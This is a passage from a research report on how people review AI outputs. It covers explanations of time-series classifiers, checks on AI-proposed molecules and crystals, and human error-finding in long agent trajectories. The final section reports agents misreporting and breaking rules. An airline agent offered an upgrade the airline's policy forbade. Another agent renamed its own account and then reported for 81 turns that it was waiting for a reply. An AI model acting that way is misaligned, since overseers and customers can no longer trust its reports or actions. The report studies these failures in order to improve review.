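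Chung and colleagues tested explanation methods on artificial signals for which they knew which frequencies distinguished the classes. The classifiers were right every time, but the best explanation method scored only 0.55 out of 1 for precision, a measure of how many of the cells it picked were correct. On real datasets, they added random noise and checked whether each method still picked the same eight features. When the methods highlighted only moments, 56% to 60% of the features stayed the same, compared with 68% to 72% when they highlighted frequencies as well. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the noise was added to the raw signal in one case and to the spectrogram in the other. Reviewers should still know that, with either approach, a little noise can change a quarter or more of the highlighted features.

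Twenty graduate students in machine learning then ranked explanations from four methods by how well they captured the essence of each class. They put the combined method first 46.6% of the time and each of the others 22% to 23%. Chung and colleagues had left out two of the nine datasets, where people would have most needed help, because the important features were very hard to tell apart. Like most of the ratings of audio explanations, these rankings measure only preference.

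### Turning highlights into rules

A rule is easier to discuss than a patch of colour. Mozolewski and colleagues describe PHAR, a system that starts from the moments LIME or SHAP has highlighted. For each moment, it looks for a range of values within which the model's answer stays the same, and it writes the ranges as an IF–THEN statement. In the toy example, the other four readings add up to 6, so the rule is "IF the third reading is above 4.5, THEN alarm".

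Each rule has a coverage, the share of series it applies to, and a confidence, the share of those series for which the model gives the answer the rule predicts. Coverage is lower if the spike sometimes comes one reading later, as in 1, 1, 2, 6, 2, where the model still raises the alarm but the rule no longer applies. Confidence is lower if some series are like 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, where the rule predicts an alarm but the model does not raise one because the readings average only 1.8. Heartbeats and machine cycles rarely start at the same point in a recording, so low coverage is likely to be common.

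Different highlighting methods also produce different rules for the same series. PHAR can merge them, for instance by keeping only shared conditions or by giving more weight to high-confidence rules. The reviewer then has only one rule to read, but can't see that the methods disagreed. An older method, Anchor, searches for rules directly instead of starting from highlights, but the number of possible rules becomes unmanageable as the series gets longer. Mozolewski and colleagues compared the methods by coverage, confidence and length, which do not show whether an engineer reading a rule would notice that the model was wrong.

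### The smallest change that would alter the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a second series, as close as possible to the first, to which the model gives a different answer. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, survey the ways of finding one. The basic approach looks for the series x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

total = λ · (f(x′) − t)² + Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

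Here x is the original series, f(x′) is the model's output for the new one, and t is an output that would give the other answer. The first term penalises a new series that does not change the model's answer, and the second penalises any difference from the original. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

For the sensor, let the target t be an average of 2.0 and let λ be 100. Leaving the readings alone gives 100 × (2.4 − 2.0)², or 16. There are two obvious ways to bring the average down to 2.0:

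| New series | Cost of missing the target | Cost of the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 2, 1 (unchanged) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 (lower spike) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6, 1.6, 5.6, 1.6, 0.6 (everything slightly lower) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An engineer would want the second series, which shows that there would have been no alarm if the spike had been a third lower. The formula selects the third because five small changes, once squared, add up to less than one large one. Adding 1 to the total for each changed reading would select the second series instead, with a total of 5 against 5.8 for the third.

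The same thing happens with real signals. In Schlegel and Seidl's tests, methods that used the basic approach changed more than 70% of the points by tiny amounts. Evolutionary methods, which breed and select many candidate series, changed as little as 10%, but they are slow. Other methods find a real series that the model puts in the other class and copy its most important segment into the original. The result tends to look realistic if the dataset contains a suitable series, but changing only one segment fails when the model responds to a gradual trend across the whole signal. Methods that work on a compressed version of the signal preserve its overall shape better, but it can be hard to say what they changed.

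A counterfactual ECG can also contain a wave that no heart could produce, and a cardiologist who sees one will rightly distrust it. A related problem occurs when a counterfactual changes one part of a signal but not the later parts that depend on it. For example, lowering a spike at noon would normally affect the readings at one o'clock. Even a realistic counterfactual describes the model's decision boundary, not the true one. In the sensor example, the counterfactual would lower the spike in the same way whether or not the machine is about to fail. Schlegel and Seidl note that research has concentrated on algorithms and still needs to test whether clinicians and other users find these explanations helpful.

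### Redrawing the signal with fewer lines

Another approach is to remove detail the model does not need. A widely used algorithm, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, draws a straight line from the first point of the series to the last and finds the point farthest from that line. If the distance is greater than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm keeps the point and repeats the process on each side of it. Otherwise, it drops all the points between the two ends. With a tolerance of 2, the sensor's readings become a triangle with corners at 1, 6 and 1.

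Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, judge such drawings by two measures. Complexity is the share of the original points that remain, and loyalty is the share of series for which the model gives the same answer before and after simplification. The triangle preserves the model's answer. Its values along the lines are 1, 3.5, 6, 3.5, 1, which average 3.0, so the alarm still sounds. But the series with the lower spike (1, 2, 4, 2, 1) becomes 1, 2.5, 4, 2.5, 1, which raises its average from 2.0 to 2.2, so the model would raise an alarm for the drawing although it raised none for the signal.

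Across 28 datasets of short series, the best of four algorithms kept an average of 22% of the points at 95% loyalty and 12% at 80%. On four datasets with smooth, repeating signals, 2% to 6% of the points were enough for 95% loyalty, but on a set of outlines with 37 classes, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker needed 138 line segments for a series of 176 points.

A loyal simplification is guaranteed to keep only what the model uses. If a classifier ignores P waves, a perfectly loyal simplification of an ECG may replace them with a straight line, even when a cardiologist needs them to see that the classifier is wrong. Reviewers should therefore have the original signal beside the simplified one.

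Marti-Perez and colleagues designed the drawings for people but tested them on GPT-4.1, a language model. For each of eight two-class datasets, they showed it four simplified examples of each class and asked it to predict how the classifier would label 50 more. Its best accuracy averaged 82%, with 39% of the points kept. Very simple drawings lacked necessary information, and complete series seemed to contain too much. On the ECG dataset, GPT-4.1 did best with 53 segments, although 12 were enough for 95% loyalty. There is no evidence yet on whether the 12-segment or the 53-segment drawing would suit a person better.

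### Choosing examples to summarise a model

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know how it behaves in general, but nobody can look at every series. The *INSIGHTS* method (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) picks a handful of examples for people to look at.

It takes a dataset and scores every moment in it for importance in several ways. One score rises with the steepness of a trend. Another rises when a value leaves its normal range and then levels off, so that extreme values don't dominate. A third measures sudden changes:

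score = (expected slope − actual slope)²

If blood pressure had been rising by 1 unit a minute and then fell by 3 a minute, the score would be (1 − (−3))², or 16. If it had kept rising at the same rate, the score would be 0. In each round, INSIGHTS takes the highest-scoring candidates on one of these measures and adds the one that differs most from the examples it has already chosen. It stretches and compresses time when comparing two examples, so the same surge a minute later does not count as new.

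On artificial data with four types of event, a six-example summary from INSIGHTS included all four. ProtoDash, an existing method that looks for representative examples, included three, and random choice included one. The weakness of INSIGHTS is that someone must decide in advance what counts as important. If the model fails on quiet stretches that none of the scores rank highly, the summary won't show it. Because the examples are deliberately unusual, the share of bad predictions among them doesn't measure how often the model is wrong overall. Users can also ask for some average examples, which helps a little.

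Eini Porat and colleagues showed three intensive care clinicians summaries from all three methods, in random order, and asked what they could tell about a model that predicted heart rate. The INSIGHTS summary prompted comments on the widest range of behaviour. One clinician noticed that the model relied too much on the last three readings, which matched how it worked. The clinicians who started with another summary learned more when they later saw INSIGHTS, while the one who started with INSIGHTS learned nothing further from the others. But the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy with every summary, even the random one, which they found mostly useless. The study had only three clinicians and one model, so this may only reflect that the model was good.

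The larger study had 103 participants, mostly recruited from science and engineering courses. Each saw six examples of a model's predictions of share prices, chosen by INSIGHTS for 49 people and by ProtoDash for 54. The model simply repeated the previous price with some noise. Participants then answered four questions, each time picking that model's predictions from three sets. The INSIGHTS group got 77% right and the ProtoDash group 68% (guessing would give 33%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although Eini Porat and colleagues say in their abstract that INSIGHTS improved understanding. The difference came from the two harder questions, on which the INSIGHTS group did about 20% better. The INSIGHTS group also rated their summary as more complete and the task as less demanding.

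No group did the task without a summary, so the study can't show how much either summary helped. Recognising a model's habits helps in choosing between models, but it is a different skill from catching a wrong prediction.

### Whether plotted signals are unintuitive

Marti-Perez and colleagues justify simplification by claiming that time series, unlike text and images, "are not intuitively understandable to humans". They point to an earlier tool that let people edit a series and watch the classifier's answer change, but people without expertise could not make use of it.

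The ECG results partly support the claim. Medical students know how the heart works, but they still misread more than half of the traces in tests. Accuracy rises steadily with training, though, and the right training may not take long. In Kraik and colleagues' audit, students who had special instruction from cardiologists agreed with them on a sample of 30 ECGs with a kappa of 0.8. After about four minutes of explanation, students found more crackles in lung recordings by looking at a spectrogram than by listening. Participants in the share-price study also did far better than chance after a brief introduction to the graph.

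The contrast with images is also too sharp, because some images, such as mammograms, take training to read, as does legal text. Ease of reading seems to depend on whether the viewer already knows the patterns. An untrained person can recognize a dog in a photograph but hasn't learned the patterns in a heartbeat signal, and none of these studies compared the same people on equally familiar images and signals. A short course in the relevant patterns may therefore help a reviewer more than a simpler plot, though nobody has compared the two.

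However, learning to read a signal does not teach someone how a model uses it. A cardiologist learns which shapes indicate disease, but a neural network may respond to features that no textbook describes. The three intensive care clinicians could read the plots easily, but they still wanted to know what had driven the individual predictions.

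## Judging molecular structures proposed by AI

Chemists learn to read drawings of molecules much as cardiologists learn to read heart traces. But unlike a heart trace, which records something that happened in a patient, a drawing of a newly proposed molecule shows only what has been proposed.

### One molecule in three forms

Alanine is one of the amino acids that cells link together to make proteins. Chemistry software usually stores it as a line of text in a notation called SMILES:

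`N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`

The letters stand for atoms, round brackets enclose branches, and the equals sign marks a double bond. Software adds most of the hydrogen atoms. In other molecules, lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings (flat, unusually stable rings such as benzene), and matching digits mark the two atoms that join to close a ring.

The carbon in square brackets has four different neighbours: the nitrogen, a hydrogen, a CH₃ group and an acid group. They sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid and can be arranged in two ways, which are mirror images of each other. The sign `@@` means that, seen from the nitrogen, the other three neighbours run clockwise in the order the string lists them. With a single `@` they run anticlockwise, so `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O` is the mirror image. The first string is L-alanine, which cells use in proteins, and the second is D-alanine, which bacteria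 build into their cell walls.

A single character is easy to overlook, and its meaning depends on the rest of the string. `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` has only one `@` but is also L-alanine, because the string starts from a different neighbour of the chiral carbon.

In a flat drawing, a solid wedge marks a bond that points towards the viewer, and a dashed wedge marks one that points away. The wedges let a chemist tell the two mirror-image forms apart, and a drawing without them fits both. A three-dimensional model always has one handedness or the other. If the text doesn't specify which, the software that builds the model has to pick one, and the result looks as definite as if the text had specified it.

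| Form | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Unclosed brackets, unmatched ring digits | Atoms with too many bonds, wrong handedness, anything about shape |
| Flat drawing | Atoms with too many bonds, missing or unwanted groups | Strained rings, atoms that collide, handedness if there are no wedges |
| Three-dimensional model | Strained rings, collisions, poor fit against a protein | Whether the molecule really takes this shape, handedness if there is nothing to compare it with |

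The SMILES string `CC(C)(C)C` represents neopentane, a real compound. `CC(C)(C)(C)C` looks similar but gives one carbon five bonds, which is impossible. A chemist would immediately notice the fifth bond in a drawing.

Text can also hide a mismatch between a molecule and a model's account of it. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, give an example of what they call transparent reasoning. The model describes a molecule with an acid group and two methoxy groups (each an oxygen with a CH₃ attached), and proposes replacing one methoxy group to make the molecule dissolve better. The new molecule should therefore still have the acid group and one methoxy group, but the string the model writes has neither. The explanation reads well and the molecule is possible, so a reviewer would probably have to draw it to notice the mismatch.

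### How far chemists agree

In 2002 the drug company Pharmacia asked 13 medicinal chemists to review about 22,000 compounds and reject any they considered undesirable. The company had divided the compounds into 11 lists and secretly added the same 250 compounds to each. Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004), in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, report that the chemists were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected. A senior chemist had already rejected all 250 repeated compounds, so the test could not show whether chemists agree more about good ones.

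In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to pick the ones worth developing from about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that can serve as starting points for drugs. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, judging 7% of all the fragments bad and 1% good.

The researchers also compared the chemists' choices using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that counts shared rejections as well as shared picks. Two people who pick at random but equally often would score about a third, and less if one picks more often than the other. When chemists saw the same fragments again, their choices were moderately consistent with their earlier ones, with an average similarity of 0.52. The average between two different chemists was 0.28. Some of this disagreement is about how choosy to be, which signal detection theory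 calls the criterion. One chemist picked 7% of the fragments and another picked 97%. Those who said they were choosing only the best picked 13% on average, while those who said they were excluding only the worst picked 61%.

The chemists were poor at explaining their choices. They named about eight relevant properties on average, but statistical models could reproduce most chemists' choices reasonably well from one or two. One chemist didn't mention size, although it was the best predictor of that chemist's picks. A property that predicts someone's choices isn't necessarily the one they had in mind, because many molecular properties are correlated. Still, the method recovered at least four criteria from simulated choices that used that many, so it could have found more than two in the chemists' choices. A chemist's stated reason for rejecting an AI proposal may therefore be a poor guide to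 what the AI should change.

It may be easier to choose between two molecules than to judge one alone. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, showed chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked which they would rather pursue. In two preliminary rounds, agreement between chemists, measured by kappa, was 0.40 and 0.32. When chemists saw the same pair twice, kappa between their first and second choices was 0.60 and 0.59. With the two options chosen about equally often, two chemists would make the same choice on about 66% to 70% of pairs, and one chemist would repeat a choice about 80% of the time.

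Choung and colleagues then used more than 5,000 choices by 35 chemists to train a model that gives every molecule a score, with lower scores for more attractive molecules. In essence, it works as follows:

probability that a chemist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

If molecule A scores 1 and molecule B scores 2, the model predicts that chemists will prefer A 73% of the time. The model's AUC for predicting choices rose from 0.60 after 1,000 pairs to 0.74 after 5,000, where 0.5 is chance. That is a fair result given how often the chemists disagreed. But the model learned to predict chemists' preferences, and the study did not test whether the molecules they prefer make better drugs.

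Agreement also depends on how specific the question is. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts judge written answers from an agent that runs drug-discovery software. To judge completeness, the experts had notes on what an answer should contain, and kappa was 0.63. On relevance, clarity and whether the agent had kept to its task, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.27.

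### Telling AI proposals from real compounds

In *From Benchmark to Bench* (October 2026), Llompart, Guner and colleagues tested whether chemists can tell an AI agent's proposed compounds from those made by human chemists. The agent had worked on past projects from three drug companies without seeing the compounds that the companies' own chemists went on to make. In each of 12 questions, four medicinal or computational chemists saw one of the agent's proposals beside a similar compound from the real project and said which was AI-generated. Neither the individual chemists nor the group did reliably better or worse than chance.

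The test was very small, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the agent's work. With 12 questions, a chemist would need 10 right answers to do reliably better than guessing. If all four chemists answered every question, they made 48 judgments, and a group that got half of those right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

Recognising a molecule's source is also different from judging its quality. A useless molecule would pass this test if it closely imitated a project's existing compounds, and an excellent one might fail because no chemist would have thought of it. In another 11 questions, which were closer to a real review, the chemists chose which of several compounds to test next. They showed no preference between the real compounds and the agent's, but nobody had made the agent's molecules, so there was no way to tell whether the chemists had chosen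 well. The last five questions were about the agent's reasoning, which the chemists found broadly plausible but incomplete.

Results like these also depend on how the AI generates molecules. *A Turing Test for Molecular Generators* (2020) found large differences between generators on three tests of this kind. The generator that did very well on all three used matched molecular pairs, which are pairs of known molecules that differ by one small change. It applies changes that chemists have made before, which presumably helps its proposals look human.

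Chemists have also compared AI and human plans for making molecules. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, took key reaction steps from published syntheses and from their AI system's routes to the same molecules. Ten chemists rated 148 steps without knowing their source. They rated the two groups almost equally feasible, and the published steps slightly higher for strategic value. The comparison somewhat favoured the AI, because it included only the 47 of 70 molecules for which the AI's overall strategy resembled the published one. The raters also came from the research groups of three co-authors.

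Armstrong and colleagues take the result as evidence that the AI's steps are comparable to those of experts. But chemists had already carried out the published steps in a laboratory, and nobody had tried the AI's. Unless the raters could tell which reactions work, their equal ratings are little evidence that the AI's steps are about as likely to work as the published ones. The raters may well have been unable to tell, since they hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, was 0.23 for feasibility and between 0.13 and 0.24 for the other ratings.

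### What automatic checks catch and miss

The simplest check applies the rules of valence, which limit how many bonds an atom can form. A carbon atom has four, and an uncharged nitrogen usually has three. Software also checks that every ring closes and that aromatic rings have a possible arrangement of bonds. These checks take a fraction of a second and reliably catch errors such as a carbon with five bonds.

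Such errors were common in small general-purpose language models. Malikussaid and Nuha gave 100 chemical tasks to one such model, with 8 billion parameters, and reported impossible structures in 42.3% and unreadable strings in 38.7%. They do not explain how 100 tasks produced fractions of a percent. Specialised generators make far fewer errors. In Llompart and colleagues' four GSK projects, 97% to 99% of the molecules from the generator REINVENT were both valid and distinct.

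Both forms of alanine pass this check, so it can't detect a molecule with the wrong handedness. It also passes molecules that are unstable, toxic or pointless. In *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, Özcelik and Grisoni (2025) analysed about a billion AI designs and found that some of the designs the models produced most often were valid but unsuitable for drug research, consisting only of simple pieces such as benzene rings and amines.

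Scores for whole collections of molecules can also be misleading. One popular score measures how closely a collection resembles known active molecules, but Özcelik and Grisoni found that it also improves as the collection grows. For two of three proteins, a set of molecules known to be inactive scored better than a set of other active molecules because the inactive set was about nine times as large.

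A second check estimates how easy a molecule would be to make. Llompart and colleagues used a synthetic accessibility score, which depends on how complex the molecule is and how common its fragments are in known molecules. The score catches many elaborate structures that would take years to make. But it is calculated without searching for a synthesis route, so it can make a complex molecule look too hard to make when it is one step from a cheap natural product, or make an unworkable combination of common fragments look too easy.

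Chemists seem to agree more about how easy compounds are to synthesize than about which ones are attractive. Kutchukian and colleagues cite two earlier studies that report r², the share of variation that chemists' ratings have in common. For ease of synthesis, r² was 0.73 to 0.84 in one study and 0.50 to 0.63 in the other, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for how drug-like a compound was.

Route planners test more strictly whether a molecule can be made. They work backwards from the molecule, one reaction at a time, until they reach ingredients that a laboratory can buy. If a planner finds no route, that may only mean that it lacks the right reactions. AiZynthFinder, a widely used planner that relies on a fixed library of reactions, found complete routes for only 13.8% of the 1,098 natural products that Armstrong and colleagues tested, even with up to 30 minutes for each. On a subset with simpler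 structures, it found routes for 80%. Armstrong and colleagues' own system, in which a language model proposes the reactions and AiZynthFinder completes the easier parts, found routes for 63.9% of all the molecules. But these figures count a molecule as solved when its route reaches purchasable ingredients, even if some of the reactions would not work.

Proposed crystals have the same problem. The *Material Discovery Bench* from the company Discovered Materials tests how well language models find new heat-conducting materials for computer chips. The best of seven models averaged four materials per run that passed the computational tests, but only one of its materials had a plausible synthesis route, and the other six models found none that did.

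The third check uses a set of tests called PoseBusters to assess whether a docked pose, a prediction of how a drug molecule sits in a protein, is physically plausible. Some tests cover the molecule itself, such as whether bond lengths and angles are normal, rings that should be flat are flat, and atoms are far enough apart. Others cover its fit with the protein, such as whether the two overlap.

Reviewers need to know which of these tests were run. In the four Sanofi projects, Llompart and colleagues told their agent that a pose had to pass PoseBusters. But they ran only the 12 tests on the molecule itself, so a molecule could pass while overlapping with the protein. Even the full set can't show that a pose is right, because a molecule may fit into the wrong pocket, or into the right pocket back to front. A plausible pose also doesn't show how strongly the molecule binds.

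Docking also requires the protein's structure, which is often itself predicted. AlphaFold, the best-known structure predictor, gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its surroundings would match an experimental structure. A score above 90 is considered very high, and one below 50 often marks a stretch with no fixed shape. Viewers usually colour the structure by this score, so a reviewer can see at once which parts to distrust.

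Crystallographers can check a predicted protein structure against experiment. They pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein and calculate a three-dimensional map of its electron density, which is highest where the atoms are. Then they place the predicted structure in the map and see whether its atoms lie in the regions of high density. Many AlphaFold predictions fit closely, but some parts that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence don't. A side chain may point the wrong way, or two sections may each have the right shape but sit at the wrong angle to each other.

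The second error can go unnoticed because pLDDT mainly measures confidence in each amino acid's immediate surroundings. AlphaFold also gives a predicted aligned error, which estimates the error in the position of one part relative to another, and a reviewer should look at both. Neither score shows whether the protein will change shape when a drug binds. High confidence therefore doesn't confirm the details that matter for docking, though low confidence is still a useful warning.

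### The A-Lab's diffraction patterns

An experiment settles a question only if someone interprets it correctly. The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and software identifies the product and plans the next attempt. According to the abstract of the original November 2023 *Nature* paper, reproduced by the literature service QxMD, the A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it tried to make.

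The software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the layers of atoms in a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers, which produces a row of peaks. In a method called Rietveld refinement, the software calculates the peaks that a candidate structure would give and adjusts the structure until they match the measured peaks as closely as possible.

Nearly identical diffraction peaks can support very different conclusions. Suppose the predicted crystal contains two metals that alternate in a regular pattern. A known material may contain the same metals in the same proportions, but randomly distributed over the same positions. The main peaks are then nearly identical, and the regular pattern adds only a few weak ones. A program that tests only the regular structure may find a good match and report a new compound even if the sample is the known material.

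In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalyzed the A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also judged that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable.

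In a 2026 *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's builders, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, acknowledge the concerns about both identification and novelty. They reanalyzed the patterns by hand, upholding 36 of the 40 reported successes and judging the other four inconclusive, and reviewers checked the new analysis. They also explain that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

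The correction concedes much of what the critics said about novelty, but the two sides still disagree strongly about how to identify the products, although both are experts reading the same patterns. The builders have an interest in the answer, but they also re-examined the data in detail and under review. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming such products with a second, independent kind of measurement, which would be better evidence than another reading of the same peaks.

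Reviewers can also apply two rules from *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). To judge disorder from a powder pattern, they should fit both an ordered and a disordered structure. To judge novelty, they should search the literature as well as the main crystal database, which doesn't include every reported compound. The paper cites another project that made 7 of 16 predicted materials, six of which had apparently been reported before.

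The A-Lab still uses automatic identification, but people now check the results. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the program Dara ranked possible combinations of crystals by how well they fitted each pattern, and human experts then evaluated its analysis. How much this helps will depend on whether the experts consider alternatives to the top-ranked combinations or only check how well those combinations fit.

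### Colouring atoms by influence

Many tools that predict a molecule's properties can colour its atoms by their influence on the prediction. The simplest way to measure that influence is to change one part of the molecule at a time and see how the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.80 chance of being toxic. If replacing its nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens) with a hydrogen lowers the chance to 0.30, the software colours the nitro group dark red. If replacing a CH₃ group lowers it only to 0.78, that group stays pale.

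The model may have learned only that many toxic molecules in its training data had nitro groups, without learning when those groups are harmless. A chemist who knows that nitro groups can be toxic would probably still find this picture convincing. The method also handles rings badly, because removing an atom breaks the ring and the model has to make a prediction for a very different molecule, perhaps unlike any it trained on. It is also hard to show with one colour per atom that two groups matter only in combination.

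Such pictures can fail to show a molecule's handedness. Many models work from lists of molecular fragments that leave it out, so they make the same prediction and produce the same colours for both mirror-image forms of alanine. A chemist who knows that only one form will fit a protein couldn't tell from the colours that the model doesn't distinguish between them.

Choung and colleagues similarly averaged the scores from their model of chemists' preferences over all the molecules that contained a given fragment. Phenols and long carbon chains scored poorly, while pyrimidines and other rings common in modern drugs scored well. They take this as a sign that the model has learned sensible patterns. The results match what chemists expect, which is evidence that the model is plausible, but a reviewer should not use such a list to reject molecules, because some useful drugs, such as paracetamol,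 are phenols.

Chemists may want a different kind of explanation. For *MolecularCanvas*, Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed six drug design specialists who had used generative AI. Several found it hard to judge whether a suggestion was reliable or new. One said that AI-generated molecules needed "extremely strong proof" before colleagues would agree to make them. The researchers built a tool that lets chemists mark which parts of a molecule to keep or change, and attaches evidence to each suggestion, such as links to papers and database records. These links help a reviewer check a claim about the molecule, which is what Fok and Weld think explanations should do, whereas coloured atoms mostly give information about the model.

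Twelve people tried the tool and rated it useful, but the study did not measure whether they chose better molecules. In a direct test of coloured atoms or linked evidence, chemists would judge predictions about molecules whose properties a laboratory had already measured, and many of those predictions would be wrong.

### What only synthesis and assay can settle

Even experts can't always tell from a drawing whether a reaction will work. Armstrong and colleagues describe an attempt by Jieping Zhu's group to make melonine, a complex plant compound, using a ring-closing reaction. The group specialises in such molecules and thought the idea was worth weeks or more of laboratory work. It failed because two parts of the molecule collided before the reacting atoms could meet. The AI system later proposed the same kind of ring closure, but with a double bond in place of a single one, which should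 prevent the collision. Zhu, a co-author, considers this version more likely to work, but this is an expert's opinion that the researchers have yet to test, as they plan to do.

Once chemists have made a molecule, they still need an assay to find out what it does. An assay is a laboratory test that measures, for example, how strongly the molecule binds to a protein or how well it dissolves. Llompart and colleagues found that whether their agent met its goals depended on the accuracy of its prediction models, not on how it generated molecules. In one GSK project, the goal was a solubility outside the range of the model's training data, so its predictions there were little more than extrapolation. A chemist could not have seen this by looking at the proposed structures. All the properties reported for the agent's proposals were predictions, even in the projects where it met its goals.

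Assays can also give misleading results. A sample may be impure or contain the wrong mirror image of the molecule, and some compounds interfere with the test and appear active when they aren't. Chemists therefore confirm the structure of what they have made and repeat promising results with a different kind of assay.

This feedback covers only the molecules that a reviewer accepts. Chemistry World's *Trusting our intuition too strongly highlights how little we know* suggests that chemists look through the 100 best-selling drugs and imagine seeing them for the first time as early test results. An honest chemist would soon find some they would have rejected, perhaps including metformin, one of the most successful medicines ever. In a real project, nobody would discover such a mistake, because nobody makes or tests the rejected molecules. Lajiness and colleagues add that rejecting one compound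 effectively rules out similar ones too. To learn how often its chemists wrongly reject molecules, a company would have to make and test a random sample of those they had turned down.

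## How reliably people find errors in long agent trajectories

Most of an agent's trajectory is ordinary text, which doesn't take the training to read that a heart trace or a structure drawing does. It is hard to review because it is long, and because a reviewer often can't judge one step without remembering a much earlier one.

### What a trajectory contains

Each step of a trajectory usually has a thought (the agent's written reasoning), an action (such as a command or a click) and an observation (what the computer returned). Some agent software doesn't record thoughts, so the reviewer has to guess why the agent acted as it did.

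*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 49-step run in which a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change the flights in a booking. The customer would also like business class if the upgrade costs no more than $200. The agent changes the flights. Upgrading both would cost $408, so the customer asks about upgrading only the outbound flight. The airline's rules, which the agent received at the start, require all flights in a booking to be in the same class.

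| Step | What the agent did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignored the customer's preferred hours when searching for flights | Nothing, because the next step still found a suitable flight |
| 13 | Left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums | Wrong cost estimates, but the task was still possible |
| 25 | Offered to upgrade only the outbound flight | The run failed |
| 27 | Tried to make the change | The payment failed, because the system charged for two business-class seats |
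| 33 | Proposed splitting the payment, which the system can't do | More failed attempts, until the agent passed the customer to a human |

Human annotators chose step 25 as the cause. A reviewer who reads backwards from the end will see the failed payments first and may blame the gift card, as the agent did. Reading forwards, a reviewer will find several real but less important mistakes, including the first two in the table, before reaching step 25. That step is polite and its arithmetic is correct, so the reviewer has to remember a rule from before the conversation began to see what is wrong with it.

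An agent's mistake often shows no visible sign until many steps later. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 619 failed runs by agents that operate desktop software. The median delay before the error became visible was 17 steps. In 60% of the runs where the error became visible, it did so only at the final step. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of the runs it came more than 100 steps before the end.

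An agent's later checks can make a wrong figure look more reliable. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel-planning agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of a two-night stay. It later checked the budget and corrected the cost of food and activities, but kept the wrong figure for the room. A reviewer who sees those corrections might reasonably assume the rest of the budget is right.

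An agent's steps can also look sensible because they all rest on the same false belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which would have been reasonable if the message had gone to Alex.

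A careful reader could have discovered that it hadn't, because the record showed both the renaming and the real recipient. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of 95 failed runs, evidence against the agents' mistaken beliefs appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages are estimates, but they suggest that the record usually contains the evidence reviewers need.

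### How one mistake leads to others

The largest of these studies covers 2,518 runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 1,851 runs of tasks in a computer terminal, 565 of software repair and 102 of biological data analysis. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. The counts in the paper imply this breakdown:

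| | Task solved | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 | 779 | 1,122 |
| No single first mistake | 808 | 588 | 1,396 |
| Total | 1,151 | 1,367 | 2,518 |

After a first mistake, agents failed the task 69.5% of the time (779 of 1,122). This average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. After a mistake, agents still solved 72% of software repairs but only 19% of terminal tasks, which made up most of the collection. Rahman and colleagues think agents recovered more often in software repair because it comes with tests that show whether a fix works. They call the recovery findings "directional" because the samples were smaller.

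Agents that noticed their mistakes were barely more likely to solve the task. AI models judged whether the agent ever acknowledged in its later reasoning that something had gone wrong, and in 38.5% of the runs it never did. Agents that noticed their mistakes solved 76% of the software tasks, the same as those that didn't, and 18% of the terminal tasks, compared with 16%. A reviewer who reads "I made an error earlier" in a trajectory should still check whether the agent fixed it.

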